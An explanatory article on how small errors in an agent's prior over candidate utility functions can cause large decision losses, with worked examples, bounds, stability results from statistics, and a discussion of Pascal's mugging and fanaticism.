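# Prior sensitivity: how small errors in an agent's beliefs about its goals can cause large losses

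## What is a prior over utility functions, and what counts as an error in it?

Most textbook treatments of decision theory allow an agent to be uncertain about the world but assume that how much it values each outcome is known. An artificial agent that acts for people rarely starts from known values, because its designers cannot write down exactly what those people want. One solution is for the designers to assign probabilities to several candidate goals and have the agent choose the action that does best on average across them. Prior sensitivity is how much the value of the agent's choices depends on getting those probabilities right.

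In one example, an assistant program has to buy a train ticket for a user who asked only for "the best one". The program cannot tell whether the user cares about a low price or an early arrival. Three trains run that day.

| Ticket | Value if the user wants a low price | Value if the user wants speed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow train | 10 | 0 |
| Express | 0 | 10 |
| Semi-fast train | 6 | 6 |

Each column of numbers is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome (or to the action leading to it), where higher is better. In the ordinary theory, the agent knows its utility function and is uncertain only about what its actions will bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it.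 In the ticket case, the program knows what each train does but not which column applies.

A prior over utility functions is the set of probabilities the agent gives to the columns before it sees evidence about which is right. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities after the evidence. Suppose the program starts at even odds and the user then mentions a meeting at noon. If somebody in a hurry is three times as likely to say this as somebody saving money, the probability of the speed column rises from 1/2 to 3/4. According to LessWrong's *value learning* page, Daniel Dewey proposed a design of this kind in 2011, in which designers supply a pool of possible utility functions and the agent's history of interaction determines the probability of each.

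An expected utility maximiser takes the action with the highest average score. If p is the probability of the price column, the slow train scores 10p, the express scores 10(1 − p), and the semi-fast train scores 6 whatever p is. At p = 0.5 the program buys the semi-fast ticket. Above 0.6 it switches to the slow train, and below 0.4 to the express.

Averaging over candidates amounts to maximising one function, the mixture utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the columns. Let p_i be the probability of candidate u_i, and P(o | a) the probability that action a leads to outcome o. As long as P(o | a) is the same whichever candidate is right,

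Σ_i p_i [ Σ_o P(o | a) u_i(o) ] = Σ_o P(o | a) [ Σ_i p_i u_i(o) ].

On the left, the agent computes the expected utility of a under each candidate, then averages the results. On the right, it averages the candidates first, then computes a single expected utility. The two sides are equal because the order of the sums doesn't matter. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) proved the same equality for agents that act over many steps and collect a reward at each, extending a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir. Boutilier (2003) calls the averaged quantity "expected expected utility".

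Uncertainty about goals therefore does not by itself make an agent careful, because at any given prior the agent behaves exactly like one that is certain of the mixture. At even odds, the program buys the cautious-looking semi-fast ticket only because it scores 6 in both columns. If it scored 4 in both, the program would buy one of the other two tickets, with an even chance that the purchase is worthless to the user. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) raises the general worry that a weighted average of several not-quite-right functions is also not quite right.

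The equality assumes that the agent will learn nothing more about its goal before it acts. If the program can ask the user first, and asking lowers its score by 1, it buys the right ticket and scores 9 in either case, although no ticket scores above 6 under the even mixture. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyzes a version with many steps, in which the agent has a fixed chance of learning the true reward function at each step. Until it learns the function, its best policy balances average reward against its ability to do well under whichever function turns out to be right. The chance of learning determines how much weight each gets.

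A mixture also depends on the scale of each utility function, which is the gap between its best and worst values. In an example from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), an agent does not know whether it should become a banker or a doctor, and gives each probability 1/2 until it asks a parent. Money is worth 10 under the banker function, and a stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function. Ignoring the small penalty for each move, an agent that could not ask would go for the money unless the probability of "banker" fell below 1/11. The tenfold difference in scale has the same effect as tenfold odds. *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks* recalls Herman Rubin's 1987 point that a Bayesian decision uses the prior and the loss function only through their product. Somebody who sees only the agent's choices therefore cannot tell a wrong probability from a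 wrong scale. Boutilier warns that decisions of this type are sensitive to how the designers represent each utility function. Multiplying the speed column by 10 does not change a hurried traveller's preferences, but at even odds it switches the program's choice from the semi-fast train to the express.

### Three standards for a correct belief

Suppose the program gives the price column 0.65 and buys the slow ticket, and somebody complains that 0.65 was wrong.

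The complaint may mean that the designers would have chosen 0.55 if they had thought it through. In that case, the standard is a considered belief. Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues (2023) describe an "ideal" belief of this sort in *AISC team report*, written at AI Safety Camp. An agent's belief is ideal if the agent reached it by Bayesian updating from a well-specified prior, using all the explicit and implicit knowledge available to it. Their best guess is that the prior must also include whatever the designers know about where a measurable proxy for the goal stops tracking it, with rules like "don't kill people" as an extreme case. They say they are still confused about what characterises the ideal belief and whether a situation has only one.

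The complaint may instead be that the program should have known that 55 percent of the people who send such requests want a low price. Anyone with the records can check this frequency by counting. In a setting of this kind, Schwarzer and colleagues trained a model on up to 1,280 simulated robot tasks with randomly distributed goals and known rewards, and the model then inferred the reward in new tasks from demonstrations. Their optimality theorem requires the new tasks to come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so that the training data reflect the right prior. But frequencies need a population, and there is no obvious population to count for a system that one organisation builds once to serve the values of one society.

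A third possibility is to judge the prior against this particular user's true utility function. If that user wanted speed, the only prior without error gives speed probability 1, so any doubt counts as error and 0.55 is nearly as bad as 0.65. This standard also needs realisability, the assumption that the prior gives the true utility function positive probability. Demski doubts both that a "true" utility function captures human preferences at all and that, if one does, the agent's list of candidates would include it.

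A belief can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a probability of 0.55 may match the population perfectly and still lead the agent to serve a particular traveller badly. The reference belief is the distribution the agent should have held, so a claim about the loss from a wrong prior means little unless its author says which standard defines that belief.

A strict subjectivist would deny that a coherent prior can be in error. On this view, probabilities express a person's own degrees of belief, and rationality requires only that they cohere with one another. Kadane and Chuang (1976) conclude in *Stable Decision Problems* that nobody has the standing to dictate another person's opinion or loss function. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.65 and one that assigns 0.55 would therefore just hold different opinions.

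Kadane and Chuang start from personalistic Bayesianism but suggest that its standard may be too severe for many people. People usually mean their stated opinions only approximately, and hope that the errors will cause little loss. Kadane and Chuang quote Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjectivist school, who held that any opinion is "only vaguely acceptable". A subjectivist can therefore define error as the gap between the belief a person wrote down and the one they were trying to write down. The objection has even less force for a machine, because its designers write its prior and can compare it with their own considered view. Demski thinks the two will seldom match, since a prior in a working program will not be anybody's precise subjective belief and its builders can only hope that it is good enough.

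### Measuring the error and its cost

Three quantities separate the size of an error from the loss it causes. Let q be the reference belief and p the agent's actual belief. Let a_q and a_p be the actions that maximise the mixture utility under q and p respectively.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With finitely many candidates, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two distributions give to each candidate.

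- The program holds 0.65 on price and 0.35 on speed, and the reference belief is 0.55 and 0.45.
- The distance is ½(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10.

The size of the gap between two beliefs contains no information about utilities. Beliefs of 0.70 and 0.80 on price are also 0.10 apart, but both lead the agent to choose the slow train, so that error causes no loss.

Expected loss is the utility an agent loses by acting on the wrong belief, averaged over the reference belief. It equals U_q(a_q) − U_q(a_p), where U_q is the mixture utility under q.

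- At 0.65 the program buys the slow train, which scores 6.5 by its own belief and 5.5 by the reference belief.
- The reference belief recommends the semi-fast train at 6, so the expected loss is 6 − 5.5 = 0.5.

Realised loss compares the same two actions by the one utility function that is in fact right.

- If the user wanted speed, the semi-fast train was worth 6 and the slow train 0, so the realised loss is 6.
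- If the user wanted a low price, the values were 6 and 10, and the realised loss is −4: the error paid off.

Averaging the two realised losses over the reference belief, 0.45 × 6 − 0.55 × 4, gives the expected loss of 0.5. Expected loss is never negative, but realised loss can be negative or many times larger than the expected loss. An operator who sells tickets to a hundred thousand travellers will see an average loss of about 0.5 per traveller, although each traveller in a hurry loses 6.

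Only part of that traveller's loss comes from the error. The express, the best option, was worth 10, and the slow ticket was worth 10 less. Four of those units come from ignorance, since even the reference belief would have led the traveller to take the semi-fast train, and the other 6 come from the error. If the reference is the true utility function instead, the reference action is the express, so the error accounts for the whole loss, and expected and realised loss are both 10.

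### Where the question comes from

Statisticians worried about wrong priors well before anyone proposed giving a machine a prior over goals. Mervyn Stone studied decision procedures under wrong prior distributions in 1963. In the same year, Edwards, Lindman and Savage showed how sufficiently informative data can lead people with different initial opinions to similar ones. Their test of robustness was whether the resulting distributions are close together. Kadane and Chuang instead asked whether the decisions are nearly as good, and allowed for errors in the loss function as well as in the opinion.

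In the construction that Kadane and Chuang published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 1978, a person writes down an approximate opinion and an approximate loss function, then picks a decision whose expected loss under them is within a small margin ε of the minimum. The true opinion and loss function lie on a sequence that converges to the approximate ones. At each point on the sequence, the excess loss is the decision's expected loss under the true opinion and loss function minus the lowest expected loss possible under them. The 1976 version calls this excess the "worth of knowing the truth". The problem is strongly stable if the excess goes to zero as the approximations improve and ε falls, for every such sequence and every such choice of decision. Only some familiar problems are strongly stable.

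The unknown in this construction can be a fact about the physical world or the identity of the right utility function. In the second case, loss is negative utility, and the value of knowing the truth is an expected loss in the sense above, with the true opinion as the reference belief. Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, credit the 1978 article with the first precise concepts of stability for Bayesian decisions, where statisticians had often relied on a vague appeal to continuity. More recently, Stanca (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Choice*, treats robustness to the prior as a kind of continuity and applies a measure of it to climate mitigation and portfolio choice.

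Fischer and colleagues came to the question through AI alignment, while studying soft optimisation, which means choosing high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. They asked what an agent must know about its utility function for ordinary maximisation to be a mistake. They observed that in some situations an agent is "very sensitive to prior specification", with a large effect on the true utility it achieves. This observation rests on discussion and toy examples, not a theorem or measured rate, but they give reasons to expect trouble. Priors are hard to specify, and exact updating is often computationally infeasible. The highest-scoring actions also tend to be ones the designers have little data about, so the prior has the most influence on how the agent evaluates them.

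An agent's prior can still be wrong if the agent assigns probabilities to different possible priors. If it thinks 0.55 and 0.75 are equally likely to be the right probability for the price column, it acts exactly as if it had assigned 0.65, which can also be wrong.

When the prior contains no error, the agent holds the ideal belief q, and maximising expected utility under q is optimal. By definition, a_q has the highest average utility under q, so no other rule does better on that average. The chosen action may still turn out badly, but an agent with that knowledge could not have made a better choice.

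Every remedy for prior sensitivity therefore helps only if the belief contains an error. Suppose a program's belief in the price column is 0.65, and a cautious rule makes it always buy the semi-fast ticket. The rule avoids an average loss of 0.5 if the reference belief is 0.55, but causes an average loss of 0.5 if the reference belief is also 0.65. The same is true of asking the user, because a maximiser with the reference belief and the option to ask would already ask whenever doing so raised its expected utility.

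## When is a small error in the prior harmless?

A small error in the prior causes only a small loss on average, as long as no candidate utility function has too large a scale. Suppose the best and worst available actions differ in value by at most B under each candidate. If the agent's belief p is at total variation distance d from the reference belief q, its expected loss is at most 2Bd.

The proof uses only two actions: a_q, which is best under q, and a_p, which is best under p. Let D_i = u_i(a_q) − u_i(a_p) be the advantage of a_q over a_p under candidate u_i.

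1. By definition, the expected loss is Σ_i q_i D_i.
2. The agent picked a_p, so by its own belief a_q has no advantage: Σ_i p_i D_i ≤ 0.
3. Subtracting a quantity that is zero or negative cannot make a number smaller, so Σ_i q_i D_i ≤ Σ_i (q_i − p_i) D_i.
4. Every D_i lies between −B and B, so the right-hand side is at most B Σ_i |q_i − p_i|. The absolute differences add up to 2d, so the loss is at most 2Bd.

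The result does not depend on the number of actions or candidates. Adding a constant to any utility function also leaves the result unchanged, because the proof uses only differences in value.

The ticket program gives the price column a probability of 0.65, and the reference belief gives it 0.55, so d = 0.10. Each column runs from 0 to 10, so B = 10 and the bound is 2, four times the actual expected loss of 0.5. Step 4 adds 1 of the extra 1.5 because it allows for an advantage of 10 in each direction, while the semi-fast train is worth 4 less than the slow train in the price column and 6 more in the speed column. Step 3 adds the other 0.5 because it leaves out the margin by which the program rated its own choice higher (6.5 against 6).

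In some problems, the expected loss equals the bound 2Bd. Suppose an agent gives two functions equal probability and must choose between two actions. The first action is worth 1 under the first function and 0 under the second, and the second action is worth 0 under the first function and 1 under the second. The agent is indifferent and chooses the second action. If the reference belief is 52/48 in favor of the first function, the expected loss is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. Here B = 1 and d = 0.02, so 2Bd is also 0.04, and no constant smaller than 2 would work for every problem.

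The bound grows with the scale of the utility functions. If the designers multiply the speed column by 10, B rises to 100 and the bound rises from 2 to 20. A tighter bound multiplies the error in each candidate's probability by that candidate's scale and adds the results, which gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 11. Designers should therefore check the probabilities of the candidates with the largest scales most carefully.

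Two other kinds of error add to the bound. If the agent chooses an action whose expected utility, under its own belief, is within ε of the best, the bound rises by ε. If the designers misstate the values in the utility functions by up to η, it rises by 2η, because the error can make the chosen action look better and the best action look worse. The bound for a single decision is then 2Bd + ε + 2η. An agent that repeats the decision can incur the loss each time until evidence corrects its belief.

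### Near ties

A small expected loss can come with a large realised loss. Suppose the reference belief assigns probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to two utility functions, and the agent's belief reverses them. One action is worth 1 under the first utility function and 0 under the second, and the other action has the opposite values. Under the reference belief, the first action has an expected value of 0.51, but the agent takes the second, which has an expected value of 0.49. The expected loss is 0.02, but the agent loses 1 if the first utility function is correct.

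The expected loss is 0.02, but the agent always either loses 1 or gains 1 from the error. It loses 1 if the first function is right, because it gets 0 when it could have had 1, and gains 1 if the second is right. Across many users the gains and losses nearly cancel, but an organisation that builds one system for one society gets only one of the two outcomes. For that organisation, the error is a nearly fair bet with everything at stake.

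An error of size d can change the choice between two actions only if their expected values under the reference belief differ by at most 2Bd. If a small error does change the choice, the loss under that belief is therefore also small, so a changed choice is a poor sign of how large the loss from an error is on average.

If the agent can also choose a compromise worth 0.9 under both functions, it does so under either belief, since neither of the other actions has an expected value above 0.51. The error no longer changes the choice, so the expected and realised losses are both zero. The agent would abandon the compromise only if it gave one of the functions a probability above 0.9. A compromise worth 0.505 would not have helped, because at both 51/49 and 49/51 one of the other actions has an expected value of 0.51.

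With the compromise available, near ties still occur, but at different beliefs. If the reference belief is 89/11 and the agent's is 91/9, the agent gives up the compromise, worth 0.9, for an action worth 0.89 by the reference belief. The expected loss is only 0.01, but if the second function is right, the agent gets 0 instead of 0.9.

Operations researchers studied how far a belief can move before the decision changes. Isaacs (1963), in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, derived a formula for how sensitive a decision is to subjective probability estimates. In a reexamination with the same title, Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968) described six ways to help a decision maker who is not fully satisfied with any set of probabilities. One is to compute the smallest change in the probabilities that would make a different alternative best, for which they gave an algorithm.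 For the ticket program at 0.65, that change is 0.05, because the semi-fast train becomes as good as the slow one at 0.60.

That distance does not reflect how much a change of decision would save. Pierce and Folks (1969), in *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution*, looked instead for the nearest prior at which switching decisions would save a fixed amount ε. At any closer prior, the original decision is within ε of the best. For the ticket program, the nearest such prior is 0.55 when ε = 0.5, which is 0.10 away, and 0.40 when ε = 2, which is 0.25 away. The general bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.5 only up to a distance of 0.5 / (2 × 10) = 0.025, a quarter of the distance calculated for this particular problem.

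### Diminishing returns

An agent that can adjust its action in small steps often loses much less than the general bound allows. Suppose it divides a budget of 1 between two goods and is unsure which one its users value. If it spends x on the first good, the outcome is worth ln x under the first utility function and ln(1 − x) under the second, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra bit of spending on a good adds less value than the one before.

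An agent that gives the first function probability p maximises p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x). The maximum is at x = p, so the agent's spending matches its probabilities. If the reference probability is q, the agent should have spent q on the first good, and the expected loss is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is the average over candidates, weighted by the reference probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the reference probability to the agent's probability. It is zero only when the two beliefs agree, and swapping them generally changes its value.

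With a reference weight of 0.5 and an agent's weight of 0.4, the expected loss is about 0.02. The realised loss is also moderate, at 0.22 if the first function is right and −0.18 if the second is. The error here only moves a tenth of the budget from one good to the other, whereas in the near tie it reversed the decision.

If value is linear in spending, the two functions are x and 1 − x. The agent then puts the whole budget into the good with the larger weight, so a small error can move the whole budget to the other good by changing which weight is larger.

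| Reference weight on the first good | Agent's weight | Expected loss with linear value | Expected loss with logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.081 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |

The two kinds of value have different units, so we can compare only how fast the losses shrink. From the top row to the bottom, the error shrinks tenfold. The linear loss also shrinks tenfold, but the logarithmic loss shrinks about a hundredfold.

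The difference is visible on a graph of expected utility against the probability of the first function. Each action is a straight line, and the highest line at each point gives the value of the best action, W. An agent with belief p chooses the action whose line is highest at p, so its expected loss is the gap between W and that line at the reference belief. With only a few actions, W is made of straight pieces that meet where two actions tie. The loss is zero up to the next tie and then grows in proportion to the distance beyond it. With logarithmic value, W is a smooth curve that touches the agent's line at p, so the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error when the error is small.

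Psychologists call this pattern a flat maximum. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, found that when people choose a response from a continuum, fairly large changes in the response often make very little difference to the expected payoff. They remark that others had already rediscovered flat maxima "with dismay" about a dozen times. Experimenters who paid subjects for accurate responses were dismayed because a careless subject could earn almost as much as a careful one. Winterfeldt and Edwards's examples include proper scoring rules, payment schemes under which people do best by reporting their true probabilities. The budget problem with logarithmic value has the same mathematics as one of these schemes, the logarithmic score.

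Their general statement needs a qualification. The loss shrinks with the square of the error only if expected utility levels off around the best action. The budget with linear value also offers a continuum of choices, but the best choice lies at one end of the range, and every step away from it reduces expected utility by the same amount.

Diminishing returns do not protect against a probability of zero. An agent that gives the first function a weight of 0 spends nothing on the first good, and ln 0 is minus infinity, so the expected loss is infinite whether the reference weight is 0.5 or 0.01. In the second case the total variation distance is only 0.01, but the bound does not apply because B is infinite. Small positive weights are far less dangerous. With a reference weight of 0.5, the expected loss is about 1.6 if the agent's weight is 0.01 and about 2.8 if it is 0.001. For the same reference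 weight, a rule that each good must get at least 1 percent of the budget would also limit the loss to about 1.6, because it keeps spending away from zero, where the logarithm falls without limit.

### When the candidates form a continuum

So far, the agent has had to choose between only two utility functions, but a heating controller may have to consider every temperature that a user might prefer. Total variation distance can then greatly exaggerate an error. If the controller assigns probability 1 to the user preferring 20.00 °C and the reference belief assigns probability 1 to 20.01 °C, the distance between the two beliefs is 1, the largest possible, although the error hardly matters.

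Kadane and Chuang therefore define stability using a weaker notion of closeness, called weak convergence. A sequence of distributions converges weakly to a limit if the average of every bounded continuous function under the sequence converges to its average under the limit. For example, distributions that put all their probability on 20.01, then 20.001, then 20.0001, and so on converge weakly to the distribution that puts all its probability on 20, although each is at total variation distance 1 from it. When the list of candidates is finite, weak convergence and convergence in total variation are equivalent.

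In the general form of their definition, both the agent's inputs and the truth can vary. Let θ be the unknown, such as the preferred temperature, and let D be a decision. At stage n, the agent has opinion G_n and loss function W_n, while the true ones are F_n and L_n. Both opinions converge weakly to a common limit H, and both loss functions converge to a common limit V, uniformly over all θ and D. The agent picks any decision D_n whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum by its own inputs. The pair (V, H) is strongly stable if

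lim_{ε↓0} lim sup_{n→∞} [ ∫ L_n(θ, D_n) dF_n(θ) − inf_D ∫ L_n(θ, D) dF_n(θ) ] = 0

for every choice of the sequences and decisions. The bracket is the excess loss at stage n, and the upper limit (lim sup) ensures that it cannot keep returning to a large value as n grows.

If the excess vanishes only for some particular choice of near-best decisions, Kadane and Chuang call the pair weakly stable and call that choice the stabilizing decision. They suggest taking the stabilizing decision in a weakly stable problem, as protection against error, and reassessing both the opinion and the loss function in an unstable one. They also prove that the errors in the loss function do not affect the classification, so testing a problem with V in place of both L_n and W_n is enough.

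By their main positive theorem, a decision problem is strongly stable, whatever the opinion, if the loss is bounded and is continuous in θ uniformly in the decision. Uniformity means that for any value of θ and any tolerance, there is a range around that value within which no decision's loss changes by more than the tolerance.

The proof divides an interval containing almost all the probability into finitely many pieces, each short enough that no decision's loss changes much within it. The expected loss of any decision then depends almost entirely on the probabilities of the pieces, which converge. Values outside the interval add little because the loss is bounded and their total probability is tiny. Every decision's expected loss therefore converges, and a single n is large enough for all of them.

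The last step resembles the proof of the 2Bd bound. Suppose each decision's expected loss under the agent's opinion is within 2ε of its expected loss under the true opinion. The agent's decision is within ε of the best under its own opinion. Switching to the true opinion can raise the expected loss of the agent's decision by 2ε and lower that of the best decision by 2ε, so the agent is within 5ε of the true optimum. Unlike the 2Bd bound, the theorem gives no rate, so designers cannot use it to work out how accurate a belief has to be.

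The continuity condition rules out losses that jump. Suppose the controller has two modes, one right for people who prefer 20 °C or less and the other right for everybody else, and using the wrong mode gives a loss of 1. If the controller is certain that the user prefers exactly 20 °C, it picks the first mode. If the user prefers a higher temperature, the loss is 1, however small the difference. The loss is bounded, but the problem is unstable because the agent assigns positive probability to the exact point where the loss jumps. Kadane and Chuang show that a two-decision problem of this kind is strongly stable if the prior assigns zero probability to the threshold itself.

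Squared error meets both conditions when θ and the decision are confined to a closed, bounded interval. Suppose the preferred temperature lies between 15 and 25 °C, and the loss is the squared difference between that temperature and the controller's setting. The best setting is the average preferred temperature under the belief, so a wrong belief adds an expected loss equal to the squared difference between the averages under the wrong and correct beliefs. If the total variation distance between the beliefs is 0.05, the averages differ by at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 degrees and the added loss is at most 0.25. The general bound, with B = 100, is 10.

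Restricting θ to an interval matters because squared error is unstable under every prior if θ can be any real number. Absolute error grows more slowly and is strongly stable even on the whole real line, as long as at least one decision has a finite expected loss.

Kihlstrom (1971), in *The Use of Approximate Prior Distributions in a Bayesian Decision Model*, gave conditions under which approximate priors lead to nearly optimal decisions. His theorem assumes that the approximate distribution functions converge to the right one, with distance measured by the largest vertical gap between them. Under his conditions, the chosen decisions converge to the best one, and their expected values under the right prior converge to the best decision's expected value.

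Kadane and Srinivasan report a later theorem, proved by Salinetti in 1994, for losses that meet certain regularity conditions. It says that a problem is stable if and only if, for every sequence of priors that converges to the agent's prior and for every ε, it is possible to pick decisions within ε of the best that stay within a bounded range. The theorem concerns a milder version of strong stability, in which the agent's prior is fixed and only the truth varies. The heating controller satisfies the boundedness condition automatically, because its dial has a lowest and a highest setting.

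### Restricting the available actions

A limited set of options also protects the agent in Stanca's framework, which concerns the value of a decision problem, meaning the highest expected utility the agent can achieve. Each option is an act, a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. For an agent unsure of its goal, the state can be which utility function is right, and the outcome is the action's utility under that function.

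Stanca calls a preference robust if the value of the problem converges whenever a sequence of beliefs converges weakly to the agent's belief. This convergence also makes the loss vanish. The loss is the gap between the best achievable value and the value of the agent's chosen act, and both approach the same number as the true belief approaches the agent's belief.

He shows that robustness holds whenever the set of available acts is compact. A set of acts is compact if every infinite sequence of acts in it has a subsequence that converges to an act in the set, where the distance between two acts is the largest difference between their outcomes in any state. Every finite set of acts is compact, and so is the set of ways to divide wealth between a safe asset and a risky one whose return is bounded and varies continuously with the state.

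When the set of acts is compact, a small error in the prior changes the value only slightly, but it can still change which act is best. In the near tie without the compromise, the value is the larger of p and 1 − p, which has no jump at even odds, but the best act switches there. Stanca calls a preference strongly robust if near-best acts under the changed beliefs also converge to an act that is best under the original belief. With a compact set of acts, this holds whenever there is only one best act.

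An observer can rarely test robustness by changing what somebody believes, so Stanca proposes changing the options instead. The observer alters each act on an event of small probability so that the altered act has the same expected utility under the old belief as the original act has under the new one. Stanca proves that a preference is robust exactly when choices among such altered acts can stay close to an original best act as the alterations shrink. In his example, an investor puts about 72 percent of her wealth into a risky asset. If her preference were not robust, tiny alterations would lead her to invest a very different share.

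Stanca also measures how sensitive a problem is. If f* is the best act under belief P, and C is a set of alternative beliefs, the measure is

m = sup_{Q∈C} ∫ u(f*) dQ − ∫ u(f*) dP.

The measure m is the largest rise in the expected utility of f* as the belief moves from P to another member of C. It comes from a formula for the slope of the value. When the problem is robust and has one best act, a tiny move from P towards Q changes the value at the same rate as if the agent could not change its act. Multiplying the utility function by 10 also multiplies m by 10, so the size of m has no meaning by itself. Stanca instead uses the ratio between two beliefs' measures, which this scaling doesn't affect, to compare agents who share a utility function and achieve the same expected utility.

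Stanca's application to portfolio choice compares an investor who believes that returns follow a normal distribution with one who believes they follow a Student's t-distribution, which gives extreme returns more probability. The measure ranks the second investor as more robust. She puts 11.8 percent of her wealth into the risky asset, while the first puts in 12.1 percent. But the utility function in this example explicitly penalizes extreme outcomes, so the ranking may not hold for investors with other preferences.

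Unlike expected loss, m doesn't account for what a better choice would have been worth. The ticket program shows the difference if C contains every belief within 0.10 of the program's own. With a belief of 0.55, the program buys a ticket for the semi-fast train, which is worth 6 at every belief, so m is zero. But if the reference belief is 0.65, the slow train would have been worth 6.5, so the expected loss is 0.5. With a belief of 0.85, the program buys a ticket for the slow train, whose expected utility ranges from 7.5 to 9.5 over C, so m is 1. The expected loss is still zero, because the slow train is the best choice at every belief in C.

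Kadane and Srinivasan measure sensitivity by how fast the best decision changes as the prior changes, taking the largest rate over a chosen class of priors. A decision that never changes would get a perfect score, so they compare only decisions that are optimal for some prior and loss function. For smooth, strictly convex losses in a stable problem, they show that the decision changes at most in proportion to a small change in the prior. The resulting loss shrinks with the square of that change, as it does for the heating controller and the budget with logarithmic value.

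## Which decision problems turn a small error into a large loss?

The bound of 2Bd is a weak guarantee when the scale B is very large, and no guarantee when B is infinite. A small error in the prior can therefore cause a large loss if one candidate utility function has enormous stakes. The loss can also be large if the designers wrote the candidates on mismatched scales or left out a variable that matters.

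### Large or unbounded stakes

Squared error was safe for the heating controller because its temperatures had limits. Suppose instead that an agent must choose a number D to match an unknown θ, which can be any real number, and its loss is (θ − D)². The best choice is again the mean of its belief. The agent is certain that θ is 0, so it chooses 0.

In an example that Stanca takes from Kadane and Chuang, the correct belief is the agent's belief with a probability of 1/n moved to the point n². The mean of the correct belief is then (1/n) × n² = n. The agent should have chosen n, so its expected loss is n².

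- With n = 10, the error moves a probability of 0.1 to the point 100. The best choice is 10, and the expected loss is 100.
- With n = 100, the error moves a probability of 0.01 to the point 10,000. The best choice is 100, and the expected loss is 10,000.

When the error shrinks tenfold, the loss grows a hundredfold. In Kadane and Chuang's 1976 version, the probability 1/n moves only as far as the point n. This shifts the mean by 1 for every n, so the expected loss stays at 1 however small the error becomes. In general, moving a probability d over a distance M results in a loss of (dM)², so if M has no limit, no value of d is small enough to guarantee a small loss.

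Requiring the beliefs to be close in total variation, a stricter measure, doesn't prevent the large loss, because the total variation distance between them is 1/n and so they converge in that sense as well as weakly. The loss is the same when the error is reversed and the agent believes in a remote possibility it should have ruled out. If it gives the point 10,000 a probability of 0.01 when it should be certain of 0, it chooses 100 and again loses 10,000.

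How much a small error in belief matters depends largely on how fast the loss grows with the distance between the choice and the true value. Under absolute error, the best choice is the median of the belief, and moving 1 percent of the probability to 10,000 leaves the median at 0. Designers who use squared error because the algebra is easy also make the best choice sensitive to remote possibilities.

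A bounded problem with only two actions can be almost as bad. Suppose an agent can act or refrain. Refraining is worth 0 under both of its candidate utility functions, while acting is worth 10 under the first and −1,000,000 under the second. Under the reference belief, the second function has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the agent assigns it 1 in 10 million.

| | By the agent's belief | By the reference belief |
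|---|---|---|
| Probability of the second function | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 |
| Expected gain from acting | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Expected harm from acting | 0.1 | 100 |
| Expected utility of acting | 9.9 | −90 |

The agent acts, and its expected loss is 90, nine times the most it could have gained. The total variation distance between the beliefs is only about 0.0001, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only about 0.0006. The error looks serious only in the ratio between the two catastrophe probabilities, which is 1,000.

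Acting and refraining are equally good when the probability of catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000. If the true probability were 1 in 10,000, an agent that believed it was 1 in 50,000 would be wrong by a factor of five but lose nothing, because it would still refrain. An agent can lose far more by wrongly acting than by wrongly refraining. If it believed the probability was 1 in 10,000 and the true figure were 1 in 10 million, it would refrain and lose only 9.9.

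A larger harm also lowers the threshold. If the harm were 1 billion, the agent would have to know whether its probability was above or below 1 in 100 million.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives an extreme case of this pattern in a short dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a reward the next day. Pascal maximises expected utility, and his utility function counts happy days without an upper limit. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. He assigns a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion to the mugger having magical powers and delivering on any promise, however generous. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one.

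Every quantity in the story is finite, so the puzzle isn't about infinity. If Pascal makes a mistake, it may be that he gives the same probability to promises of every size. He is more careful earlier in the dialogue, when he thinks the mugger much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. If his probability for a promise of N days had always stayed below 1/N, no promise would have been worth his wallet. But a prior that falls this fast has to be right about probabilities far too small for anyone to check. For the mugger's final offer, the break-even probability is 1 in 10¹⁸. Pascal's figure is 1 in 10¹⁶, and if he had chosen 1 in 10¹⁹ he would have kept his wallet.

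Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent is making a mistake. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) uses "fanaticism" to mean preferring a tiny probability of an arbitrarily large value to a guaranteed modest one. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) extends the term to disasters, so that a fanatic also holds that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. Such a fanatic might refuse the gain of 10 in the catastrophe example at any positive probability of catastrophe, as long as the possible harm was large enough.

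A series of trades makes fanaticism hard to avoid. Suppose an agent has a guaranteed prize and can trade it for a 99 percent chance of a prize a million times better. It can then keep trading, each time cutting the probability of winning by 1 percent and making the prize a million times better. Each trade looks attractive by itself, but after 2,300 of them, the chance of winning anything is below 1 in 10 billion.

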